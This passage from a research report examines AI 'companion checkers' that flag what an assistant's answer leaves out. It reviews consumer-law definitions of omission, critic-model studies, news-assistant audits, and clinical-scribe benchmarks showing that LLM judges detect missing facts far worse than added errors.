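# Companion AI models that tell users what another AI's answer left out

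## What a companion checker is and what counts as an omission

A companion checker is a second AI model that works on behalf of someone using an AI assistant. It reads the assistant's answer as it appears and points out what is missing. Such a tool could be useful because an answer can lead its reader to a bad decision even when every sentence in it is true. Researchers have built prototypes that show live warnings beside a chatbot, including the warden and AI Watchdog, and a few related products are on sale, but a companion checker for omissions is still mostly a proposal.

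Suppose someone with a sore back asks an assistant which painkiller to buy. The assistant recommends ibuprofen, gives the right adult dose and suggests taking it with food. This is all correct, but the person also takes warfarin, which slows blood clotting, and the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. A pharmacist would probably have asked about other medicines first. A companion checker would put a short notice beside the answer, such as "If you take a blood thinner, speak to a pharmacist before using ibuprofen."

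The assistant in this story is the *primary assistant*, the AI whose answer the user asked for. The *companion checker* is the AI that reads that answer and advises the user (it is unrelated to the "companion" chatbots that people talk to for friendship). The notice is a *flag*. The missing warning about bleeding is an *omission*, which is information that the user needed for the purpose at hand but that was missing from the answer. If the assistant had given the wrong dose, that would have been an *added error*, a false or altered statement in the answer. Researchers often call this an "error of commission."

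A checker can test an added error, such as a wrong dose, by looking for evidence against the sentence that states it. An omission leaves no sentence to test, so the checker first needs some idea of what should be there. One method, *enumerate-then-check*, is to list the facts that a good answer should contain and then test for each one separately. Sometimes a source supplies the list, as when a checker compares an AI-written clinical note with a transcript of the consultation, but the question about the sore back has no comparable source.

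After the primary assistant writes its answer, the checker works out what the user's purpose calls for, looks for it in the answer, and judges whether any gap is serious enough to mention. It then shows a flag or shows nothing. The user reads or skips any flag, then buys the ibuprofen, asks a follow-up question or rings a pharmacist. The checker's *detection rate* is the share of answers with a real omission that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of answers without an omission that it flags. A checker may have a poor detection rate because it is too similar to the primary assistant. If both models learned from similar text, both may overlook warfarin. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that two models make on the same items more often than chance would produce.

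Users can also make mistakes, either through *overreliance*, which means accepting AI output when it is wrong, or *underreliance*, which means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. A checker could plausibly cause either, since users may assume an answer is fine when the checker flags nothing, and may reject good answers after seeing many trivial flags. The aim is *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that matches how reliable the answer is. The developer of the primary assistant can also change it in response to what checkers flag, which may make it better or worse.

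### Why an omission depends on the user's purpose

The ibuprofen answer also left out the drug's molecular weight, the date of its patent and the names of the companies that make it, but nobody would want a flag about those. Any answer leaves out almost everything that is true about its subject, and one that tried to include it all would be useless. A missing fact therefore counts as an omission only if the user needs it, and needs vary from one user to the next. The same answer may lack nothing important for a healthy person who takes no other medicines.

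In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists judged AI answers about their own papers. One question was about how engineers had characterised a set of microphones before deploying them. The system correctly named all four measurements (sensitivity, frequency response, harmonic distortion and noise floor) but left out the frequency and sound pressure used for calibration, the calibration equipment and the test environment. The experts considered this answer misleading. An engineer comparing the microphones with others would need the missing details because the performance figures depend on them, though a journalist writing one paragraph about the project would not.

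A checker therefore has to know or guess what the user wants the answer for, which users seldom say. The person with the sore back had no reason to think warfarin was relevant. The flag in the example avoided this problem by starting with "If you take a blood thinner". Conditional flags work for one or two common risks, but a checker that wrote one for every possible user would end up repeating the medicine's package leaflet.

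Omissions and added errors are also harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters), includes a case from the Belgian broadcaster VRT. Asked whether climate change was getting better, ChatGPT answered that of 219 analysed extreme weather events in 2024, climate change had intensified 25, or about 11%. In the source that ChatGPT cited, 219 was the number of disasters on record. Researchers had enough data to study only 29 of them, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%. The toolkit classes this as an omitted detail, which is reasonable because including the figure of 29 would reverse the reader's impression. But the word "analysed" is also wrong, because nobody had studied the other 190 events in detail. A checker for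 false statements and a checker for omissions could therefore both flag this answer. Studies that count omissions define them differently, which makes their rates hard to compare.

### A worked definition from consumer law

Consumer law has long faced the same difficulty, since no advertisement can contain everything about a product. Article 7 of the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) covers misleading omissions. In the original wording (the EU has since amended the directive), a trader's practice is misleading if it leaves out important information that the average consumer needs, in the circumstances, to make an informed "transactional decision", and if the omission causes or is likely to cause them to make a decision they would not have made otherwise.

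A transactional decision is any decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right, including a decision to do nothing. The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Courts have to use their own judgement about how such a person would typically react, as the test is not a statistical one. If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, or can foresee that it will distort the behaviour of an especially vulnerable group, the test uses the average member of that group.

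The rest of the article deals with problems that a checker's designer would also face. Courts must consider the medium's limits, including space and time, and what the trader did to supply the information by other means. Hiding material information, or giving it in an unclear, ambiguous or untimely way, also counts as an omission. For an invitation to purchase, which is a communication that gives the product and its price, the directive contains a fixed list: the product's main characteristics, the trader's identity and address, the full price with taxes and delivery charges, any right to cancel, and a few others. Lawmakers could use this form of enumerate-then-check because they knew in advance what kind of decision the reader would be making.

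For a companion checker, the most useful part of the legal test is whether the missing fact would have changed what the person did. The bleeding risk very likely would have, but the molecular weight would not. The legal test considers the average consumer, who does not take warfarin, so the ibuprofen answer might well pass. A checker that knows something about its user can improve on the test by considering that user instead.

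The test has weaknesses when applied to AI answers. A checker can only estimate what the user would have done with a fuller answer, and many questions don't lead to a decision. Somebody who asks whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator probably wants to understand Hungarian politics, and an answer can fail that person badly without changing anything they do. The directive also covers only traders' practices directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying products. This report uses its definition of an omission without implying that an assistant's incomplete answer breaks the law.

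### From paid evaluators to ordinary readers

The idea of having one model criticise another's output to help a person comes from AI training. Developers train assistants partly on human ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When a rater misses a flaw, the training rewards it, and the model may learn to give answers that only look good.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of short summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Evaluators received a passage, a question about one aspect of it and a summary that answered the question, and listed every flaw they could find. Some worked alone. Others also saw eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The researchers had asked people to write some of the summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot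 flaw. Assisted evaluators found that flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted evaluators. On summaries written by the model, assisted evaluators found something to criticise in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for unassisted evaluators. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the critiques valid in the assisted group and 73% in the unassisted group, so the extra critiques were not noticeably worse.

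Most of the model-written critiques concerned missing coverage. In one of the paper's examples, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. This line of research therefore began largely with omissions, though much of the later work concerns false statements. However, the critiques helped evaluators most with minor flaws, and even with help evaluators missed the planted flaw more than half the time. Both the evaluators and the model had the original passage to compare with. The task was also fairly easy, taking people only about ten minutes according to OpenAI's summary, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022).

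Saunders and colleagues also found that the models were better at detecting that an answer was flawed than at writing down the flaw, and they saw no clear sign of this gap closing in larger models. This matters for a companion checker because a general sense that something is missing is not much use to a person deciding about ibuprofen.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and compared several critiques of the altered code. The team used these comparisons to train a critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, and contractors preferred model-written critiques of this code to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT also invented bugs. Longer critiques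 were more thorough but contained more invented bugs and quibbles, so the team added a setting to adjust the balance between the two. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft commonly deleted some of its comments, and their critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's alone while including fewer invented ones.

CriticGPT attaches every comment to a quotation from the answer. This makes sense for a faulty line of code, but a missing fact has no line to quote. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) lists a related limit, that the work concentrated on errors a reviewer can point out in one place. A critic can sometimes get around this by attaching the comment to the spot where the missing material belongs. Still, CriticGPT's improvement over its predecessor came partly from catching errors other than omissions. Both systems are now several generations old and remain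 interesting for their design and for how people used their critiques.

In December 2025 the research organisation Forethought proposed giving comparable help to ordinary readers. Its *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five possible tools, two of which come close to a companion checker. One of these, "Community notes for everything", would extend a feature of the social network X that lets users write notes adding context to a post. X shows a note once a large share of readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. In Forethought's version, AI systems would write the notes, for content anywhere on the web. Classifiers would predict which notes a broad consensus of readers would find helpful, with real readers' reactions as a check, and the browser would display the note as a small card beside the claim.

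"Rhetoric highlighting" is a layer that marks persuasive but misleading passages wherever people read. The software would break a text into its explicit and implied claims, then fetch the relevant passages from cited works and other background. It would run classifiers for different kinds of rhetorical problem, estimate how serious each problem is, and choose what to show based on severity, clarity and repetition. The reader would see an underlined phrase and could hover over it for a one-line explanation.

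Neither design quite fits the ibuprofen case. Context notes supply missing information, but they depend on many people reading the same text. A private answer has one reader, so no crowd can vet the note, and Forethought estimates that the cost could be prohibitive for a single reader. Rhetoric highlighting works on any text, but it mostly flags problems in what the text says. The closest it comes to catching omissions is flagging selective quotation and buried assumptions. Forethought presented both designs as untested sketches and expected the harder problems to be social: whether people would adopt such tools, and whether they would trust good versions and distrust bad ones.

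Consumers are less able to catch a critic's mistakes than the contractors who worked with CriticGPT. Those contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about fifty minutes on each critique. Their job was to find flaws, which included rejecting bad suggestions. Somebody reading about painkillers on a phone has perhaps a few seconds and asked because they did not know the answer, so they would struggle to recognise an invented omission. A bad critique in training adds some noise to one rating among thousands, but a consumer who believes one may stop taking a drug they need.

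The researchers also knew which bugs the contractors had planted, so they could measure what the critic missed. No such list exists for a live answer to an open question. CriticGPT started from the same underlying model as ChatGPT. That was a natural choice for a developer checking its own product, but a user who wants a second opinion has reason to worry that the two models will tend to make the same errors.

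### Whether users need the help

A companion checker is worth having only if answers leave out important things fairly often and users fail to notice. There is evidence for both, though much of it comes from older models.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues give the most detailed account of how an answer can be incomplete. They worked with domain experts on 68 questions and answers about scientific papers to develop a scheme of 20 error patterns in seven categories, then tested it with ten more scientists recruited at NASA's Langley Research Center. They treated correctness and completeness separately, so a correct answer can still be incomplete. The table lists their kinds of incomplete answer and how many of the ten scientists noticed each before seeing the scheme.

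| Kind of omission | What went missing | Scientists who noticed it unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Missed main point | The paper's central argument | 8 |
| Lacking details | Specifics beneath a correct general account | 8 |
| Incomplete definition | A crucial part of a definition | 6 |
| Ignored section | A whole relevant part of the paper | 4 |
| Multimedia comprehension | The link between a table or figure and the text | 4 |
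| Incomplete references | Important citations or source materials | 2 |
| Ignored paper | One of several papers the question covered | 1 |
| Chronological gaps | Key events in a timeline | 0 |

All ten scientists noticed at least one of these. The system ran on Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model that was already old when the study appeared, so the counts can't be applied to current assistants. The kinds of omission should stay relevant for longer. A related category, answering a different question from the one asked, may be the hardest for a layperson to spot. One scientist asked how engineers make a certain optical component and got a description of its properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said. "But it's not the question that was asked."

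These were authors reading about their own papers, so they already knew what the answers should include. A checklist based on the scheme turned up few further omissions. It helped them most with fabricated citation details, which eight of the ten identified with the checklist and only one had identified without it. Most users lack the authors' knowledge. One scientist worried that readers who did not know a paper could not tell that the answer had skipped an important section. Noticing an omission takes the knowledge that the user came to the assistant to get, which is probably the best argument for having a checker.

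The largest study of answers to everyday questions is the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing was a significant problem in 31% of answers, accuracy in 20%, and missing context in 14%. Missing context meant that an answer gave too little information or too few perspectives for a non-expert to understand it fully. Copilot had this problem in 23% of its answers, compared with roughly 10% for each of the others, which the Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed to Copilot giving the shortest answers.

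The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* distinguishes missing facts from missing viewpoints. Copilot left out a fact when asked about the recovery of the sunken yacht Bayesian: a diver had died almost a month earlier, which delayed the whole operation. When asked what China exports, it drew on an article about a radio debate and gave only one side.

These figures deserve some caution. The raters worked for organisations with a stake in the results, since assistants use their reporting and may take their audience. Each question included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have narrowed some answers. Judgements also varied widely, and the rate of significant context problems ranged from 4% at one broadcaster to 24% at another. Assistants were also improving. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from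 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The problem still existed in August 2026, when *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) described chatbots that got their facts right but failed on context and judgement, although it focused more on conspiracy theories and harmful narratives than on everyday gaps.

Users could in principle find many omissions themselves by opening the sources, but few seem to. Only one in four ChatGPT users say that they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*), and people may overstate their own diligence. The EBU and BBC offer only indirect evidence about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. The Financial Times reported a fall of 25% to 30% in readers arriving from search, but this measures traffic to one newspaper, not how often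 people check a summary. Opening the cited source would have settled the question of the 219 weather events, since it contained the figure of 29. It would help the person with the sore back less, because they could open a good page about ibuprofen doses and still not know to look for warfarin.

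## Finding a missing fact when there is a source to compare with

Omissions are easiest to find when the checker has the document the answer came from. To catch the missing figure of 29 in the climate answer, it only has to compare the answer with the source ChatGPT cited. Models from early 2025 were bad at such comparisons, even when researchers had simply deleted lines from a text. Better methods now exist, but they still miss most omissions.

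### Spotting a deleted line

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, then asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share software. A short program could do this task perfectly by comparing the two versions line by line.

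The researchers scored each model with F1, which combines the share of missing lines that the model listed with the share of its listed lines that were missing. A model that copied the whole poem would therefore score badly. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71%. It scored 95% on number sequences and 87% on poems but only 31% on code, where no model did better than 40%.

Models were far better at finding added text than missing text. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter, the three models they tried scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. On deletions from the same kinds of document, those models scored between 29% and 74%. The choice of insertions may explain part of this gap, since a line from a children's novel stands out in code even without the original to compare it with.

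Fu and colleagues propose an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which most current language models draw on earlier text. Roughly, each piece of the input has a "key", and the model finds relevant text by matching a query against those keys. A deleted line has no keys to match, unlike an inserted one. To test this, the researchers put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 67% to 83%, GPT-4.1 mini's from 36% to 52% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%. These gains fit the explanation but do not establish it, because a placeholder also shows where each gap is, which would help a human reader too. A checker can't use placeholders this way, since it would have to find each gap before marking it.

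Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. This is a problem for a checker because a good answer may lack only one important thing. Letting models reason at length before answering improved scores by only 7.9%, and the reasoning was usually longer than the documents. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. However, the task was easier than a companion checker's. An assistant's answer rewords its source, so a checker has to notice missing meaning rather than missing lines.

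### Missing facts in clinical notes

The most detailed evidence about missing information comes from AI scribes, products that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 acted, simulated or scripted consultations. Of the 565 resulting notes, 31.3% had at least one confirmed failure. The failures included missing allergies, invented patient details and physical examinations that could not have happened because the consultation was by telephone.

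Omissions made up 23.1% of the confirmed failures, whereas earlier audits by human reviewers put the share between 54% and 86%. Much of this difference may come from how the reviewers decided what to count. In the census, two AI models reviewed candidate errors proposed in an earlier step and were told to reject any they could defensibly reject. When Fox and colleagues re-reviewed a sample using the same model and evidence, the model confirmed 9.3% of the candidates under this strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The strict panel also upheld only 6.1% of candidate omissions, compared with 32.2% of candidate wrong doses. If AI models are poor at recognising omissions, a count that depends on them is probably too low.

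A second paper by the same team, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested that directly. The team built 500 pairs of notes, each containing a good note and a copy with one planted error. The team works at Composo, a company that makes AI evaluation tools, and one of the methods it recommends is its own. It has published the pairs, prompts and results, so others can check them.

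To establish what a note should contain, the team had a model list the facts in each transcript, then used the list to correct the clinician's note. The corrected note became the good half of each pair. The team didn't rely on the clinicians' notes as written because all 98 that it examined had at least one material discrepancy with the transcript. The two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 such discrepancies per note, though an AI auditor applied a strict standard and one collection's notes are deliberately brief.

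Removing a fact was difficult because clinical notes contain repetition. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 44% of the attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed the team's checks. The main tests used 293 omissions. In 150, no trace of the fact remained, in 86 a fragment remained, and in 57 the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. Another 202 pairs had an added or altered statement, so the team could compare omissions directly with added errors.

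### Agreeing on how serious a gap is

Since few missing details deserve a flag, the team also needed to grade how much each fact mattered. Models using their own judgement disagreed on these grades. Two of them gave the same grade to 66% of items, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect, was only 0.177.

Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric with three grades. An error is "critical" if it might lead a competent clinician to act differently, or if it removes a safeguard or creates a hidden risk even though today's treatment stays the same. It is "supporting" if it makes the record materially weaker, and otherwise "peripheral". When in doubt, the grader picks the lower grade. The first criterion for a critical error is close to the test in European consumer law, which is whether an omission would change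 a consumer's decision. The rubric is broader because hidden risks also count, so a missing drug allergy is critical even if nobody is about to prescribe the drug.

With the rubric, kappa rose to 0.662. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure, which came from two generations of one company's model grading 171 matched items. The new figure came from models made by two different companies grading 683 items. In a matched comparison closer to the original, kappa with the rubric was still 0.50 to 0.56, so the rubric probably accounts for much of the improvement.

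Agreement between models doesn't show that their grades are right. The rubric raised the share of items one model called critical from 51% to 64%. Two clinicians who applied the rubric to different findings from the census matched the recorded grade on 25 of 32 and were never more than one grade away. One clinician was an author, and the other was otherwise uninvolved in the research.

### Why asking whether anything is missing does not work

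The usual automated check on a scribe is an "LLM judge", a language model that reads the transcript and the note and gives a verdict. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs, which combined three two-way choices. The prompt either asked only whether the transcript supported the note's contents or also asked whether anything important was missing. The judge answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It answered either once or eight times, in which case the researchers combined the answers.

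The researchers calculated how often each judge gave the flawed note a worse score than the good version, counting ties as half. A coin flip would score 0.5 on this measure, called *paired discrimination*. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

Even those scores overstate how well the judges would do in use, because a checker in use never has the good version to compare with. On single notes, the best design that gave scores flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of notes without one, a difference small enough to be chance. The yes-or-no designs that asked about completeness flagged 40% to 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of notes without one. The researchers counted a method as usable only if its false-alarm rate was 10% or lower and its detection rate was clearly above that.

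Adjusting the judge didn't solve the problem, because most adjustments only made it flag more or fewer notes, whether or not they were complete. If a judge gives complete and incomplete notes nearly the same spread of scores, lowering the threshold for a flag will catch more incomplete notes but also flag more complete ones at almost the same rate. Asking about completeness, changing the answer format and combining eight answers all had roughly this effect. They improved paired discrimination slightly but left single-note detection unusable.

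One change of wording did a little better. The judge Composo uses in its own products had an instruction that omissions are not errors. When that line was deleted, detection fell from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6% with no increase in false alarms, though the judge still flagged about one good note in eight.

The researchers also tried GEPA, an optimiser in which one model reads descriptions of a judge's mistakes, rewrites the judge's prompt, and keeps the new version if it scores better. In the most careful of three attempts, one rewritten prompt gained 5.2 points of paired discrimination on the 20 consultations that the team used to choose between prompts. On 47 consultations that the optimiser had not used, the same prompt scored 2.3 points lower than the original. The apparent gain was probably noise, which could easily mislead anyone tuning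 a checker on a few dozen examples.

### Enumerate-then-check, step by step

Enumerate-then-check replaces the question "Is anything missing?" with many specific ones, such as "Does this note record a clindamycin allergy?", which give the model something to look up. One of the benchmark's flawed notes omitted this allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic. Suppose the patient had mentioned it in passing, saying that clindamycin once gave them hives.

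In Fox and colleagues' pipeline, a model first reads the transcript and writes a numbered list of clinically important facts, each with a supporting quotation. The lists averaged 39 facts. In this example, fact 14 might be "The patient is allergic to clindamycin." The model must not see the note at this stage, because the note could steer it towards the facts that the scribe included. The software compares the prompt with samples of the note's text and stops if it finds a match.

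A second model checks the list against the transcript and removes duplicates, facts that the transcript doesn't support, and details that nobody would expect in a note. This left about 38 facts on average. The model also grades each remaining fact with the rubric, and it grades the allergy as critical.

Next, a model compares the note with the numbered list and judges whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all. It accepts paraphrases. It doesn't see the severity grades, because knowing that a fact is critical might affect how thoroughly it searches. It marks fact 14 "absent". Another model call then searches the note again for each fact marked absent, and can overturn the verdict only by quoting a passage that contains the fact. In one test, this second search overturned 26% of these verdicts but didn't measurably change how well the pipeline sorted good notes from flawed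 ones.

Finally, a rule uses the verdicts to flag the note if any critical fact is absent. In a test on 151 pairs, this rule detected 20.6% of notes with an omission at a 2.1% false-alarm rate, while averaging the same verdicts detected 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate. Averaging does worse because one serious omission can lower a note's score by less than the normal variation between notes. A note that lacks only the allergy still has 37 of its 38 facts, or 97%, while good notes averaged about 95% on the researchers' weighted version of this score.

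The pipeline's flag can include the missing allergy, its severity and a quote from the patient. In the real benchmark case, the pipeline caught the omission, which a physician confirmed. The best of the eight judge designs did not flag the note in any of three runs.

The second method puts the same procedure into a single prompt, and the researchers found it partly by accident. One of GEPA's early prompts had the judge mentally list the important facts and then check the note for each. It had worked poorly because the judge couldn't reason before answering. With a large allowance for reasoning, the judge gave almost every good note a perfect 10 using the same prompt, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower. They took the majority result of three runs.

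| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Good notes flagged | What the flag contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judge designs by score | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Best yes-or-no judge design | 42.3% | 32.1% | A verdict |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact, its severity and a quotation |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score below 10 |

Both methods did better on critical omissions. The pipeline caught 39.7% of them and the single prompt caught 58.9%. A run of the single prompt costs about a tenth as much as the pipeline, though its result in the table took three runs. The pipeline's flags are much more useful for a companion checker, because someone who learns only that an answer scored 9 out of 10 doesn't know what to ask next. How the two error rates would affect one person using a checker depends on how common omissions are.

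### What the two methods miss

Both methods almost always failed when a note lacked the main statement of a fact but still mentioned the fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes and the single prompt flagged four. In one example, the researchers deleted a finding from the examination section, but the doctor's conclusion still referred to it. This may not count as an omission, since someone who read the whole note would learn the fact. But Fox and colleagues point out that the surviving mention was under a different heading in 90% of cases, where a hurried reader could miss it. This is probably a smaller problem for a chatbot's answer of a few paragraphs, which the user is more likely to read in full.

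The methods also missed many facts that the notes left out entirely. Even the single prompt caught only 53% of these omissions. Extending the pipeline's rule to "supporting" facts would raise its overall detection rate to 59%, but the pipeline would then flag 36% of good notes, because even good notes leave out some supporting facts.

The pipeline is also weak at catching added errors because it checks only whether listed facts are present. It misses an invented diagnosis if the real facts are there too. On added and altered content, the pipeline's average score had a paired discrimination of 0.66, against 0.94 for the best of the eight judge designs. The single prompt, which also has the judge compare every claim in the note with the transcript, scored 0.98. A companion checker that used the pipeline's method would need a separate check for false statements.

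### How far the results can be trusted

The main reason for doubt is that the test may be circular. The researchers built the answer key by having a model list the facts in each transcript, and the pipeline finds omissions the same way. For most consultations, the same model wrote both lists. The pipeline could therefore be good at reproducing the answer key without being especially good at finding omissions.

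In reply, Fox and colleagues tested a crude form of enumerate-then-check with different prompts and a different model writing the list. This version scored 0.80 in paired discrimination on omissions, compared with 0.79 for a simpler version of the pipeline. They also ran the list-writing model on consultations they had scripted themselves, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the lists that came with the scripts. A physician then reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best judge design disagreed, without knowing which had reached which verdict, and sided with the pipeline on all ten.

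These replies deal fairly well with the worry about a shared model or shared wording, but they do less to show that the answer key is right. A concise note can properly leave out something that came up in the consultation. The physician judged only whether each fact was in the note, not whether it belonged there, and was also an author. In a separate exercise, the same physician graded ten facts whose absence had triggered the pipeline's rule, and at first called only one critical. After seeing the model's reasoning, the physician raised this to six and considered all ten worth recording. The researchers name the lack of independent clinical labels for the omissions as the main unresolved question.

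The advantage of enumerate-then-check does not seem to come only from using more computation. Reasoning helped the ordinary judges. One went from 0.57 to 0.67 in paired discrimination on omissions when it could reason at length, and to 0.70 when it also had the pipeline's list of facts. The simpler version of the pipeline still scored higher, at 0.79, without reasoning. Fox and colleagues estimate that having the list accounts for about a third of the improvement over an ordinary judge, and answering a closed question about each fact accounts for the rest. Reasoning also improved detection of added errors, so it did not close the gap between detecting those and detecting omissions.

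The case for the single prompt is less clear. An ordinary prompt matched it in paired discrimination when given the same allowance for reasoning. The single prompt had the advantage of giving good notes a perfect score, which made a simple threshold possible, but the researchers didn't test whether an ordinary prompt with reasoning would do the same.

The results also depend on the model. The main results come from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so the team repeated parts of the study with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two plain judges using Gemini scored 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered content, and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions, so omissions were still harder to detect. But one of these judges detected about 20% of single notes with an omission at a false-alarm rate below 4%, which no plain judge using GPT-5.4 had managed. The pipeline's lead was therefore smaller with Gemini. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%,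 the pipeline detected 22.1% of omissions, compared with 16.5% for the plain judge. Gemini's better results may be partly because its reasoning could not be switched off. Newer models have since replaced both, and the pipeline's extra steps may add less with them, though it would still have the advantage of naming the missing fact.

### What happened with real scribes' notes

The planted omissions were simpler than real ones because each flawed note had a single gap in otherwise complete text. Fox and colleagues therefore ran both methods on 261 notes from their census, all written by commercial scribes. Of these, 87 had an omission confirmed in the census, and the other 174 had no confirmed failure.

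The thresholds set on the benchmark worked poorly on real notes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22.4% of those presumed to have none. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Real notes leave out more overall than the benchmark notes, and the pipeline marked about twice as many facts as absent from each. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold on the real notes, the prompt detected 32.2% of omissions at a 5.2% false-alarm rate. They didn't reset the pipeline's rule, so it is unknown whether the pipeline has a usable setting on real notes.

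Some of those false alarms were probably correct. In their census, Fox and colleagues had a physician review nine candidate errors that the strict panel had rated as important but rejected, and the physician considered all nine genuine. A note with no confirmed failure could therefore still have real gaps. When the pipeline flagged notes with a confirmed omission, about three quarters of its flags named the same fact as the census, though this was judged by simple word matching.

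This problem would be larger for a companion checker, because assistants' answers vary far more than clinical notes in length, subject and purpose. A threshold that suits answers about medicines may be wrong for answers about the news. The checker's developer would have to set and test thresholds on answers like those users receive, and repeat the work whenever the primary assistant changed.

### Whether people have the same weakness

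Human reviewers also miss omissions, but they may not miss them more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients, which contained planted errors. They caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

This evidence is indirect. The physicians reviewed short messages without a source document, whereas the AI judges had a full transcript, and Fox and colleagues ran no human comparison of their own. Published human detection rates range from about 25% to 92%, depending on the task and on whether the reviewer has the source. The comparison suggests that the imbalance comes from how language models work rather than from omissions being inherently harder to notice, but not that a person checking the same answers would find most of what an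 AI checker misses.

### The same weakness in answers to patients

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with answers to patients' questions. It compared clinicians' judgements of completeness with those of GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 and the medically trained OpenBioLLM. The answers came from the MedExpert and HealthBench collections. An answer counted as incomplete if it left out information that could affect a patient's safety. The models had no transcript or other source to compare the answers with.

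The researchers measured performance with AUC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen incomplete answer as worse than a randomly chosen complete one. Chance is 0.5, and the judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66. A clinic using the best of these judges would still have to send at least 90% of all answers to a clinician to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. Adding worked examples to the prompt made the models flag far more answers but no better at telling incomplete answers from complete ones. Fox and colleagues found much the same with clinical notes.

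The models often gave the wrong reason even when they reached the right verdict. When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, the model fully identified the clinician's concern in only 24.6% of cases. In another 30.2%, it identified an entirely different problem. For example, a clinician thought an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy should have warned about weights that could fall on the abdomen, but the model flagged a missing list of symptoms and conditions that would make exercise unsafe. Scoring only the verdicts would count this as a success, even though a user would be alerted to the wrong gap.

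These results are limited partly because GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, was also used to check whether a judge's reasons matched the clinician's. For HealthBench, DeLucia and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to apply the clinicians' criteria to each answer, so the verdicts attributed to clinicians there partly depend on a model. None of the three judges was among the strongest models available even when the study appeared.

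The study's most detailed method resembled enumerate-then-check. For each MedExpert question, a model wrote a checklist, using similar questions with clinician-written criteria as examples, and then tested the answer against each item. The method had no source to supply the facts, and it did no better than chance with any of the three models. About 81% of its false alarms concerned details that the clinicians considered inessential.

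## Working out what an answer to an open question should have included

Most questions people ask an assistant come without a source document. Suppose a homeowner asks whether to break a fixed-rate mortgage early to get a lower rate. The assistant calculates that the new rate would save £150 a month in interest, or £5,400 over the remaining 36 months of the fixed period, and advises switching if the lender's fee for leaving early is lower than that. The arithmetic is right, but the answer leaves out the cost of setting up a new loan and the possibility that the homeowner will move house next year.

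Fox and colleagues' enumerate-then-check pipeline for clinical notes took its list of facts from the transcript. For an open question, the checker has to produce the list itself. It can use its existing knowledge, query other models, search the web, adapt a list that experts wrote for similar questions, or find out more about the user.

### Why listing is harder than judging

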